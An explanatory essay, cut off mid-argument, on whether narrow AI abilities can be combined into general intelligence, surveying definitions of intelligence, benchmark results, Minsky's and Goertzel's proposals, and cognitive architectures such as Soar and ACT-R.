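# Whether narrow abilities can be combined into general intelligence, and what abilities humans lack might add

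## Narrow abilities, general intelligence and the two questions

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees, and people have more of it than other animals do. Engineers have been trying to build machines with general intelligence since the 1950s. Two questions about it remain open. The first is whether enough narrow abilities, combined in the right way, can amount to general intelligence. The second is whether adding an ability that no human has could make a combination generally intelligent when it otherwise would not be.

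The composition hypothesis, which has weaker and stronger versions, is that narrow abilities can be combined into general intelligence even if none of them is general. If it is true, developers could reach general intelligence by collecting skills and finding a good way to connect them. Otherwise, they need some further ingredient, and it would be useful to know which. The question about non-human abilities, meaning cognitive abilities that no unaided human has to any useful degree, gets less attention. Most lists of what a mind needs start from the human mind, so they would probably omit an ability that every human lacks.

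A narrow ability is competence at one task, or one limited family of tasks, that does not carry over to others. An ability can be narrow at any level of skill. The usual example is a chess engine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

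Skill at chess, which once looked like a good test of general intelligence, is good evidence of it in people but not in machines, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game with abilities that would have served for many other games and subjects. A program can play as well without such abilities, because it is only the product of its programmers' intelligence.

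### Four definitions of general intelligence

Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, and whether a collection of narrow abilities could have it depends partly on the definition.

Legg and Hutter went through psychologists' definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An environment, in their sense, is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives actions in return. One of their examples is a game in which two coins fall in each round and the agent guesses the number of heads; an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time. The intelligence of an agent π is the reward it can expect in each environment μ, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

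Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. A system that earned full reward in one fairly complex environment and nothing anywhere else would therefore score close to zero.

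The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is hard to build a usable test from the measure, because a computer can approach its true value only in the limit.

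The formula counts only results, which matters for the composition hypothesis because a bundle of narrow parts would get the same score as a single learning method that earned the same rewards. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and they add that it could come from "many other capacities, some of which humans may not have".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, added efficiency to the definition of intelligence in an essay of 28 October 2008. He starts with optimisation power, which is how strongly a system can push the world towards a particular kind of outcome. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is this power divided by the resources the system needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making it. Natural selection has great optimisation power because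 it produced eyes and wings, but it is rather unintelligent by this measure because it took hundreds of millions of years. "Cross-domain" in the title adds breadth to the definition. A chess engine works only through chess moves, while a human player can also win by noticing that the opponent tires after four hours, which takes knowledge of people as well as of chess.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent. Chollet objects to ordinary tests because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through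 training data or built-in knowledge, and the score then doesn't show how well the system generalises. The composition hypothesis is harder to support under this definition than under Legg and Hutter's, because a collection of fixed skills, however large, would have little intelligence in Chollet's sense unless it could also produce new ones.

Critics have faulted both approaches. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Chollet's approach risks being too narrow, since its tests use one class of abstract puzzle and may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

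Under the remaining definition, a system has general intelligence if it does at least as well as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give a detailed version, which compares a system with a sample of adults across ten faculties, or broad mental functions, such as memory and reasoning. Comparison with humans is easy to explain and fairly easy to test, but it gives no separate credit for an ability that no human has. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that AI systems will have cognitive processes that people lack, and they do not present their ten faculties as a complete account of cognition.

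### Where the term AGI comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has involved a comparison with humans from the start. According to Burnell and colleagues' history, Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published under that title in 2007.

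Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI differently. They wanted a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Their description mentions learning but not humans, so the split between defining AGI as matching people and defining it as acquiring new skills is nearly as old as the term. The definition that best fits the two questions, a system at least as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks, is closer to Gubrud's.

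### How the definitions disagree about one system

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good case for comparing the definitions. Astra is a trained model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted on data, rather than from rules that programmers wrote. An AI agent is a model running in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until the task is finished. Tool use means the model calls other software while it works, such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

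The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. ARC Prize, a foundation that continues Chollet's line of tests, tried Astra on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 54.8% in a minimal set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a model of how the patrols moved. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, including its built-in tools, for this reason. They admit that this is a little odd, much like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

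By Chollet's standard, Astra does very well on these games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In line with Chollet's standard, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have deterministic rules and closed goals.

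Astra looks much worse when we count resources, as Yudkowsky does. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, and it estimates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The comparison is rough because the model's cost covers a whole set of games and includes more than electricity, but the difference is too large for these factors to explain.

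Nobody can calculate Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's formula. One guess is that it would probably be high by the standards of earlier machines, because the formula gives so much weight to small worlds with simple rules. Whether Astra meets the human-level definition depends on what else it can do, and its record on other tasks is very uneven.

### The jagged profile

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Astra's best-known strength is mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. That tier contains the benchmark's hardest problems, which are at research level, and very few people could solve even a handful of them.

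*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as a success only if the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on this index, according to the November 2026 table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

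The lower percentage shows that in about four projects out of five, a system that had solved nearly all of a research-level mathematics test fell short of the professional who had done the job. The two percentages are on different scales, and the lower one does not compare the system with a typical person, because a different specialist did each kind of project. Few architects can also produce an animation or build a video game, so an average adult working alone would fail most of the index too.

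The low points are also rising quickly. The best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*), reached 41.3% in Anthropic's table, a large gain in thirteen months but still less than half. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and a newer version of Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

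Performance is also uneven within mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This does not put Astra below human level, because no human had solved the problems either. But it does show that a system can score almost perfectly on one set of hard mathematics problems and still fail on most of another.

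Different models are also strongest in different areas. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's capability indices. In software engineering it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1.

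## What the composition hypothesis says

The composition hypothesis is that general intelligence doesn't require a general learner among its parts, so any generality has to come from the combination. If the parts could include a general learner, the hypothesis would be a truism, since nobody doubts that general minds have parts or that a system with a general learner could also contain a chess engine.

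The idea goes back to the early decades of AI research. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, recalls in Edge's *Smart Machines* that researchers had separate programs for playing chess, proving theorems and recognising printed characters, and that none could do another's task. Some people proposed combining them into something more versatile, but nobody had a good idea how. Minsky tried to solve the problem in his book *The Society of Mind*, whose *Prologue* describes a mind as many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, which produce true intelligence when we join them "in certain very special ways". Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis is about what those ways are.

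### Four grades of combination

"Combining" narrow abilities can mean at least four things, which differ in how much the parts interact. For example, suppose a man with kidney failure wants to spend ten days in Lisbon. He needs dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood, three times a week. He has four narrow programs: one finds flights, one finds hotels, one works out treatment schedules and one searches for clinics with available places.

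In a bare collection, each program answers its own kind of question and exchanges no information with the others. The man has to ask the questions, compare the answers and notice that the cheapest flight leaves in the middle of a treatment session, so he supplies whatever general intelligence the arrangement has.

The next grade adds a selector that decides which part works on a problem, and when. In its simplest form, it reads each request and passes it to one program. This works for "find me a hotel near the river", but no single program can plan the whole trip. The flight program would find the man a cheap ticket to Lisbon without arranging his treatment, and the schedule program would list sessions without arranging his travel.

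In the third grade, the parts use one another's outputs. The schedule program sets sessions for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the clinic program looks for places on those days, the hotel program searches near the clinic, and the flight program searches only the days between sessions. Together they produce a plan that none of the four could have produced alone. However, each part now has to handle whatever the previous one gives it. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) describes the same difficulty for mathematical functions. Feeding one function's output into another changes the second function's inputs, which makes such combinations much harder for a model to learn than products of functions. A fixed order can also fail easily. If the clinics in Lisbon have places only on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, the clinic program returns an empty list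 and the planning stops.

In the fourth grade, each part can change how the others work. The empty list goes back to the schedule program, which looks for a safe way to move the sessions by a day and asks the man's doctor to approve it. The flight program then drops its search and starts another for the new days, and if the fares are too high, the schedule program tries a different week. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) proposes that general intelligence needs this kind of cooperation, in which processes help each other when they get stuck. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) adds that each process must recognise when it lacks the information to do its job. This is hard for a narrow part. A clinic program might return an empty list because the clinics are full or because someone misspelt "Lisbon", and it would need to check its own work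 to tell which.

Few people think that the lowest grades would be enough. Kilov (2026) gives the clearest defence of that view in *Emergence is Overrated*, which describes AGI as an archipelago of experts, made up of millions of specialised modules with no shared principles and only weak links between them. Kilov is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing more with less by applying a few ideas to many problems, and that a vast assembly of calculators would not be intelligent.

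Kilov answers that, by that standard, much human thinking isn't intelligent either. In experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same approach works, since several weak rays can meet at the tumour. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found this solution. In another experiment, where people were told to use the story as a hint, everyone found it. Expertise also transfers poorly. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and more expert bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov argues that if we call such people intelligent, then to be consistent we must say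 the same of a machine that works in a similar way.

This evidence shows that skills often stay narrow once people have them, but not that people are only collections of skills. The radiologists could have learned to play bridge, and a one-line hint was enough to make the fortress story useful. The archipelago includes nothing that could learn a new skill or use a hint in this way. Its tenuous bridges would also have to include at least a selector to choose which of the millions of modules should act.

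### Compact and ensemble general intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (DragonGod, 2022) sets out two hypotheses about what general intelligence could be. Both build on Yudkowsky's idea of efficient optimisation across domains. An optimiser here is any process that searches for good solutions.

Under the compact hypothesis, some methods work efficiently across real-world domains without being made up of narrower methods. They don't have to work in every domain a mathematician could invent. The hypothesis requires efficiency because even random search will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers.

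Under the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, or any that exists is hopelessly inefficient. A general system instead has to choose narrow optimisers that suit the problem, create new ones when needed, and combine their results.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further than the compact hypothesis requires. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and predicts that capabilities will soar once a system gets it. A reader's reply denies that any such property is left to discover. If there were a sharp threshold, a system might gain its first several hundred narrow abilities without its builders being able to measure any progress toward general intelligence.

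Another reader pointed out that DragonGod's two hypotheses leave room for three kinds of system. One applies a single process to everything. Another builds a special-purpose process for each new class of task. The third has a fixed stock of special-purpose processes and can do little else. DragonGod replied that "ensemble" mostly meant a system that builds new processes, and that a fixed stock would be impractical because there are too many possible sets of problems.

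This reply matters for the composition hypothesis because a part that can build a process for any new class of task is already close to being general. Ensemble general intelligence, as DragonGod understands it, therefore consists entirely of narrow parts if and only if that builder is itself a combination of narrow parts. The fixed stock plainly has only narrow parts, but DragonGod thought that version unworkable. The ensemble hypothesis also rules out more than the composition hypothesis requires. Even if an efficient compact method exists, a combination of narrow abilities might work too, though perhaps less efficiently.

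#### Transfer between domains

The compact hypothesis predicts that getting better at one task will help with others. If a single method produces all of a system's predictions, improving that method on weather forecasts should also improve the system's forecasts of crop prices. Under the ensemble hypothesis, the system has to learn to forecast crop prices separately.

A single method and an ensemble differ less than they first appear to. Even with a single method, much of what a player learns about chess concerns particular arrangements of pieces and is no use in Go. And in an ensemble, a better way of building new processes would help everywhere. DragonGod accepts this but thinks the improvement would make the system faster at learning new domains, not more accurate in the ones it already had.

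Test scores offer some indirect evidence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models like people taking a set of tests and calculated how much of the variation in their scores a single underlying dimension could explain. For 19 models tested on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, that dimension explained 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% for people. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear.

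The high figures are only weak support for the compact hypothesis. Developers improve their models in every subject at once and train them on overlapping data, so later models would beat earlier ones on all the tests even if nothing learned in one subject helped with another. The 64% figure comes from only four models. A better test would be to train a model further in one subject and measure how its scores in the others change.

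DragonGod leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, partly because the human brain has specialised regions and partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. The usual answer is that real problems are not a random sample of possible ones, because the world has regularities that a good method can exploit. DragonGod treats this as a matter of degree, and expects general intelligence to look more compact the more exploitable the world is. One reader offered the counterexample of searching for high ground on a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. A searcher could gain a lot by exploiting this landscape, but only by finding the spikes and dealing with them one at a time. The real world's regularities might be similar, in which case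 exploiting them would take many narrow methods.

#### Returns to further improvement

The hypotheses also differ on how much further improvement is worth. Suppose the first month of work on predictions in one field earns $8 million, and each later month earns half as much as the one before. The total never reaches $16 million. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a developer who wants the same gains in twenty fields has to do the work twenty times. Under the compact hypothesis, work on one field also improves the others, so the developer does the work about once and earns up to twenty times as much from it. DragonGod concludes that AI would improve much more slowly in an ensemble world, and that strongly superhuman systems might never appear there because other investments would pay better.

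DragonGod calls the post "exploratory and unconfident" and gives several reasons for caution about this argument. The returns shrink rapidly under one particular way of making money from predictions, betting at the odds they imply, as an insurer does when it sells a policy. In a contest where the winner takes nearly everything, a small gain in accuracy could be worth far more than the gain before it. Prediction is also only one cognitive ability, and the returns to others may not shrink at all.

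Readers found further problems. One argued that the profit from a bet depends on the ability of the other bettors, so returns would climb steeply as a system approached human level and shrink only after that. Another asked why an AI could not learn every field, since it could run many copies in parallel. This is a good objection to the forecast of slow progress. It also shows that the returns argument does not count against the composition hypothesis, because a broad system would still be possible if it had to learn twenty fields separately, though building it would take more resources.

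### The argument for composition

The case for the hypothesis has four premises:

1. Every cognitive task breaks into subtasks.
2. For each subtask, some narrow ability is enough.
3. A builder can join these abilities so that together they do the whole task.
4. The joining needs no general intelligence.

If all four are true, a combination of narrow abilities can do every cognitive task without a general part.

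The first two premises are easy to accept if the subtasks can be as small as we like. Any computer program breaks into steps such as adding two numbers or copying a number, and none of these steps is intelligent. But as the pieces get smaller, more of the work goes into arranging them. A list of a processor's basic instructions includes every kind of step a chess engine takes, but it doesn't show how to write a chess engine. The premises are more informative, but also easier to doubt, when the subtasks are recognisable pieces of work, such as reading a timetable.

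A developer may not always be able to get a narrow ability without training a broader system, which casts doubt on the second premise. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with small neural networks. The target task was to determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a long binary string was odd or even. They trained 40 networks on this task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on a mixture that also included four easier tasks, each covering 4 of the 16 positions. Of these, 27 learned the target task within the same total number of examples, although only a fifth of the examples were of that task.

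This is probably because the networks learned the four easy tasks first and then combined the answers. The result is therefore awkward for a developer who hopes to train each part separately, but it hardly refutes the second premise, because the networks' final ability was still narrow and they seem to have got it by composition. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the task is contrived. Developers can train a self-driving car, for example, without first teaching it from a large body of general text.

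The third premise has a poor track record. In Emerj's *Putting the horse before the cart may lead the way*, the AGI researcher Pei Wang estimates that parts built separately will fail to work together "9.99 times out of 10", though he notes that nobody has proved that combining them is impossible. Joining software has since become easier. For instance, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver and used it during a game. But GPT-6 Astra, which did the joining, is a very broad model, so the example supports the third premise but not the fourth.

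The fourth premise matters most, because difficulties with the other three tend to become difficulties with it. In the Lisbon example, something has to work out that the treatment days limit the choice of flights, and that an empty list of clinics is a reason to change the schedule rather than the city. A programmer could write rules for this, but a traveller who is pregnant or has a severe nut allergy would need different rules, and a general system also has to handle needs no programmer thought of. If only a general intelligence can do that, the argument assumes what it was meant to explain.

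A defender can reply that combining abilities is itself a cognitive task, so it too breaks into subtasks that narrow abilities can do. But something must then combine those abilities, which raises the same question. The regress ends only if, at some level, a simple fixed procedure is enough. Critics of the hypothesis doubt that any such procedure could handle unforeseen tasks, and its defenders need to find one that can.

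The difficulty is greatest under Chollet's definition, because learning unfamiliar skills efficiently seems less suited to a narrow ability than most cognitive tasks are.

### Why nobody can prepare every combination

The fourth premise would matter less if developers could prepare every useful combination in advance. A system with 1,000 skills has 499,500 possible pairs of skills and 166,167,000 possible triples. If it practised each combination for one second, it would need less than six days for the pairs, a little over five years for the triples, and about 260,000 years for sets of five.

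In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) used this kind of counting to argue that a model that can handle even a tenth of all combinations of several skills must be competent at some that were absent from its training data. Such combinations far outnumber the pieces of text that any model trains on. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix*, where a model must write a short text that uses several randomly chosen skills at once. With 1,000 skills there are about 41 billion sets of four, so the training data very probably contains no text that a model could copy.

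A system that can combine skills freely has to learn only the 1,000 skills and a way of joining them. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much this can reduce the training needed when tasks have a regular form. Each of their tasks is a sequence of T steps, with D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T tasks in all. They proved that some learner can identify a new task from this family, with a probability of at least 98%, after training on D × ln(100 × D × T) randomly chosen tasks, if it gets enough examples of each. With ten operations and five steps, that is 86 of the 100,000 tasks. So few are enough because the training tasks only have to include each operation at each step, rather than every sequence.

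Their experiments with a small network built like a language model came out much as the theorem predicts. Each task had a secret set of 7 positions in a row of 15 binary digits, and the network had to infer from examples whether the digits in those positions added up to an odd number. After training on 122 of these tasks, it was more than 95% accurate on the other 6,300 or so, but only if it wrote out a running answer after each position. In a smaller version of the problem, networks that gave only the final answer did little better than chance, however many tasks they trained on.

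Abedsoltan and colleagues found that the network could handle new pairs of familiar digits, but not a familiar digit in a new place in the sequence. In a version with ten digits and three secret positions, they removed every training task that used both the fourth and the sixth digit, and the network's accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%. When they removed only the tasks in which the fifth digit came second in the sequence, accuracy on those was 45.6%, no better than guessing.

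These results support the composition hypothesis in one respect, because they show that a system can handle thousands of combinations after practising very few. They give less support to the fourth premise, because the researchers chose the order of the steps and the training examples showed the network how to join them. In open-ended work, a system has to work out for itself which skills a problem needs and how they fit together. It may also need a skill outside its 1,000, which combining those skills may not produce.

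### Possible in principle, or the likely route?

The weak form of the composition hypothesis is that some combination of narrow abilities would be enough for general intelligence. The strong form is that developers will build AGI this way. One working example would prove the weak form, but the strong form is a forecast that also depends on costs and on how well the alternatives do.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) comes close to the strong claim. It argues that societies of domain-specialist models are a more attainable and sustainable route to the practical benefits of AGI than a single all-knowing model, if they can cover enough domains, resolve conflicts and pass structured information to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a similar possibility, patchwork AGI, in which a network of cooperating systems has general capability that no member has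 alone. This possibility depends heavily on how cheaply people can deploy AI agents, because high costs would keep the network sparse. The post *Orthogonality is expensive* considers how much performance is lost as a system becomes more general. A large loss would probably lead to many specialised systems, while a small loss could allow a single general system to outcompete them.

The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), a guide to the field last updated in February 2026, distinguishes three strategies. Hybrid projects build separate functions and then connect them, but making the functions compatible is difficult. Integrated projects start with the overall architecture, which then requires deciding where one function ends and another begins, and how to coordinate them. Unified projects extend a single core technique, which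 may not be versatile enough. If a unified project reached AGI first, the strong claim would be false, but a hybrid project might still have worked.

Developers could also build AGI by combining parts that are not narrow. If a network of agents all ran on models like GPT-6 Astra, its success would not show that narrow parts are enough, because its parts would be very broad. Current practice makes this outcome fairly likely. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain were general ones, and that developers usually made a specialised model by training a general model further.

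## What cognitive architectures show about building a mind from parts

The composition hypothesis requires a simple, fixed procedure that can join narrow abilities without being intelligent itself. The closest thing researchers have built is a cognitive architecture, which is the fixed structure of a mind. It includes the mind's memory systems, its processes and the connections between them, but not its knowledge. The same architecture can play a board game or steer a robot, depending on the knowledge that people give it or that it learns.

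Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued for such designs. In 1973 he complained that psychologists were studying one small effect at a time and that their results would never add up to an account of the mind. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he called for one theory of perception, memory, learning, problem-solving and movement, because a single mind does all of these and often needs several at once. Suppose a cook reads a recipe that calls for nuts, remembers that a guest is allergic to them, and reaches for sunflower seeds instead. Separate theories of reading and memory would not explain how the memory changed what the cook reached for.

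Newell's own candidate was Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, the other leading architecture. Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour, while Soar is mainly for building AI agents. Despite their different aims, the two have become very similar.

### The Common Model of Cognition

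In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. Researchers now call their description the Common Model of Cognition, and some have compared it with brain-imaging data.

The model has five parts. Perception puts information about the surroundings into working memory, which holds the current situation, goals and intermediate results. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences for the long term. Procedural memory stores skills, usually as rules that give an action and the conditions for taking it. The motor module turns commands into movement. Apart from a direct link between perception and movement, the parts exchange information only through working memory.

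The system works in cycles. In each one, it compares the contents of procedural memory with those of working memory, selects a single action and carries it out. The action changes working memory, and the next cycle starts from there. In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. The theory has no module for planning or language because it treats both as long sequences of these cycles.

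*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains Soar with a standard puzzle that shows how the cycles work. An agent has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a supply of water, and must end up with exactly 1 litre in one of the jugs. It can fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Suppose procedural memory also contains two pieces of advice: pour from the small jug into the large one whenever possible, and otherwise fill the small jug.

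In the first cycle both jugs are empty, so the agent fills the small one. In the second it pours those 3 litres into the large jug. In the third it fills the small jug again. In the fourth it pours again, but the large jug has room for only 2 more litres, so 1 litre stays in the small jug and the puzzle is solved. At the human rate, the four decisions would take a fifth of a second, not counting the time to move the water. An agent that worked the puzzle out in its head would need extra cycles, for instance to recall from declarative memory that 5 minus 3 is 2.

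### What Soar does when no rule settles the matter

The two pieces of advice made the puzzle easy. Without them, the agent has no reason to prefer either jug in the first cycle. Soar's most distinctive feature is how it responds to this situation. The response matters for the composition hypothesis because it is a fixed procedure for handling cases the programmer did not prepare for.

Laird (2022) describes the procedure in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*. Soar splits the knowledge about each possible action into separate rules: some propose the action, some evaluate it and some carry it out. In the first cycle of the puzzle, the rules propose filling the large jug and filling the small one. If no rule favours either, Soar reaches an impasse, meaning that the available knowledge doesn't settle what to do next. Soar then automatically creates a subgoal to choose between the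 two actions.

The agent works on the subgoal with the same cycle it uses for everything else. It can imagine filling each jug in turn and look ahead from there. It finds that it can finish in four moves if it fills the small jug first but needs at least six if it starts with the large one, so it records a preference for the small jug. That settles the original choice, and the subgoal disappears.

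Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation the answer depended on, and makes those facts the conditions of a new rule. Here the rule would be roughly that if the jugs hold 5 and 3 litres, both are empty and the target is 1 litre, the agent should prefer to fill the small jug. The next time Soar gets this puzzle, it can choose at once. The rule would not help with jugs of 7 and 4 litres, because the reasoning behind it used the sizes of the original jugs.

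An impasse can also arise when no rule proposes an action, or when the agent has selected an action but doesn't know how to carry it out. If someone tells a robot to fetch a cup and it has no single rule for fetching, its subgoal is to work out how. The robot might then find the cup, go to it, pick it up and return. Each step can lead to further subgoals, until the robot reaches movements it can make directly.

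ACT-R has no equivalent of these subgoals. It learns new rules by merging two existing ones that fired in succession, and must learn the same rule several times before using it. Soar can compress any number of steps into one rule and use it immediately. This is convenient for an AI agent but unlike human learning, and Laird notes that researchers who wanted to model people closely had to make Soar learn each rule repeatedly too.

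Soar's procedure is a partial answer to the regress in the argument for composition, in which something must combine the abilities and something else must then combine the combiners. Soar uses the same simple cycle for doing a task and for working out how to do it, so no cleverer part has to take over. But a subgoal only gives the agent another chance to use what it knows. The search above worked because the agent already had rules for what happens when it fills or pours. Without those rules, the subgoal would have led to another impasse, and Yuan and colleagues point out that in theory the nesting can go on indefinitely.

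### Other accounts of how parts cooperate

Unlike the Common Model, which has few parts and a strict timetable, Minsky's society of mind has a great many parts and no timetable. In one of Minsky's examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using a process called Builder, which does little except switch on other processes that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of these includes a concept of a tower, and no part oversees the whole. If Builder keeps conflicting with Wrecker, the process for knocking the tower down, the process in charge of play grows weaker and a rival such as hunger or sleep takes over. This is the closest of these accounts to a combination of narrow abilities, but Minsky's book contains sketches of such societies, not a working program.

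The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously at the same time and compete to put information into a very small workspace, where it becomes available to all the others. Suppose a man is reading a novel when he smells smoke. The smell replaces the novel in the workspace, so memory can supply the fact that he left a pan on the stove, while other processes plan a route to the kitchen and start him moving. The process that detected the smoke needed no information about which others could use its output.

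With broadcasting, no selector has to know what every part can do. The system must still rank the messages, so that smoke counts for more than the end of a chapter. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) describes LIDA, an architecture whose attention mechanisms follow Baars's theory, and researchers have since reported workspace-like structure inside language models. But the theory is about people, and Goertzel finds it unclear whether Baars meant it to apply to minds unlike ours.

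Cognitive synergy, in which processes help one another when they get stuck, is Goertzel's own proposal for a principle that would cover other minds too. The 2017 paper gives a formal model of it, starting with what it means to be stuck. A process looks at the patterns it might bring about in the system's memory or behaviour and gives each one four numbers between 0 and 1:

- *g*, how far the pattern tends to go with achieving the system's goals in the near future
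- *c*, how much evidence supports that estimate
- *e*, how likely the process thinks it is to bring the pattern about with the resources it has
- *d*, how much evidence supports that second estimate

The process is then stuck to the degree

stuck = 1 − max(*g* × *c* × *e* × *d*)

where the maximum is over all the patterns. If the best option scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.18 and the process is stuck to degree 0.82. In other words, a process is stuck when it can't find a step that would probably help and that it has good reason to trust.

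Two processes have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. This condition means that they get stuck at different times, but not that either can help the other. For example, a process that translates French and one that predicts the weather might meet the condition even if neither ever produces anything the other can use.

Goertzel fills this gap with a conjecture about costs. If A and B have synergy, it should often be much cheaper for A to hand over its problem than to solve it alone:

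cost(translate from A to B) + cost(take the step in B) + cost(translate back to A) ≪ cost(take the step in A)

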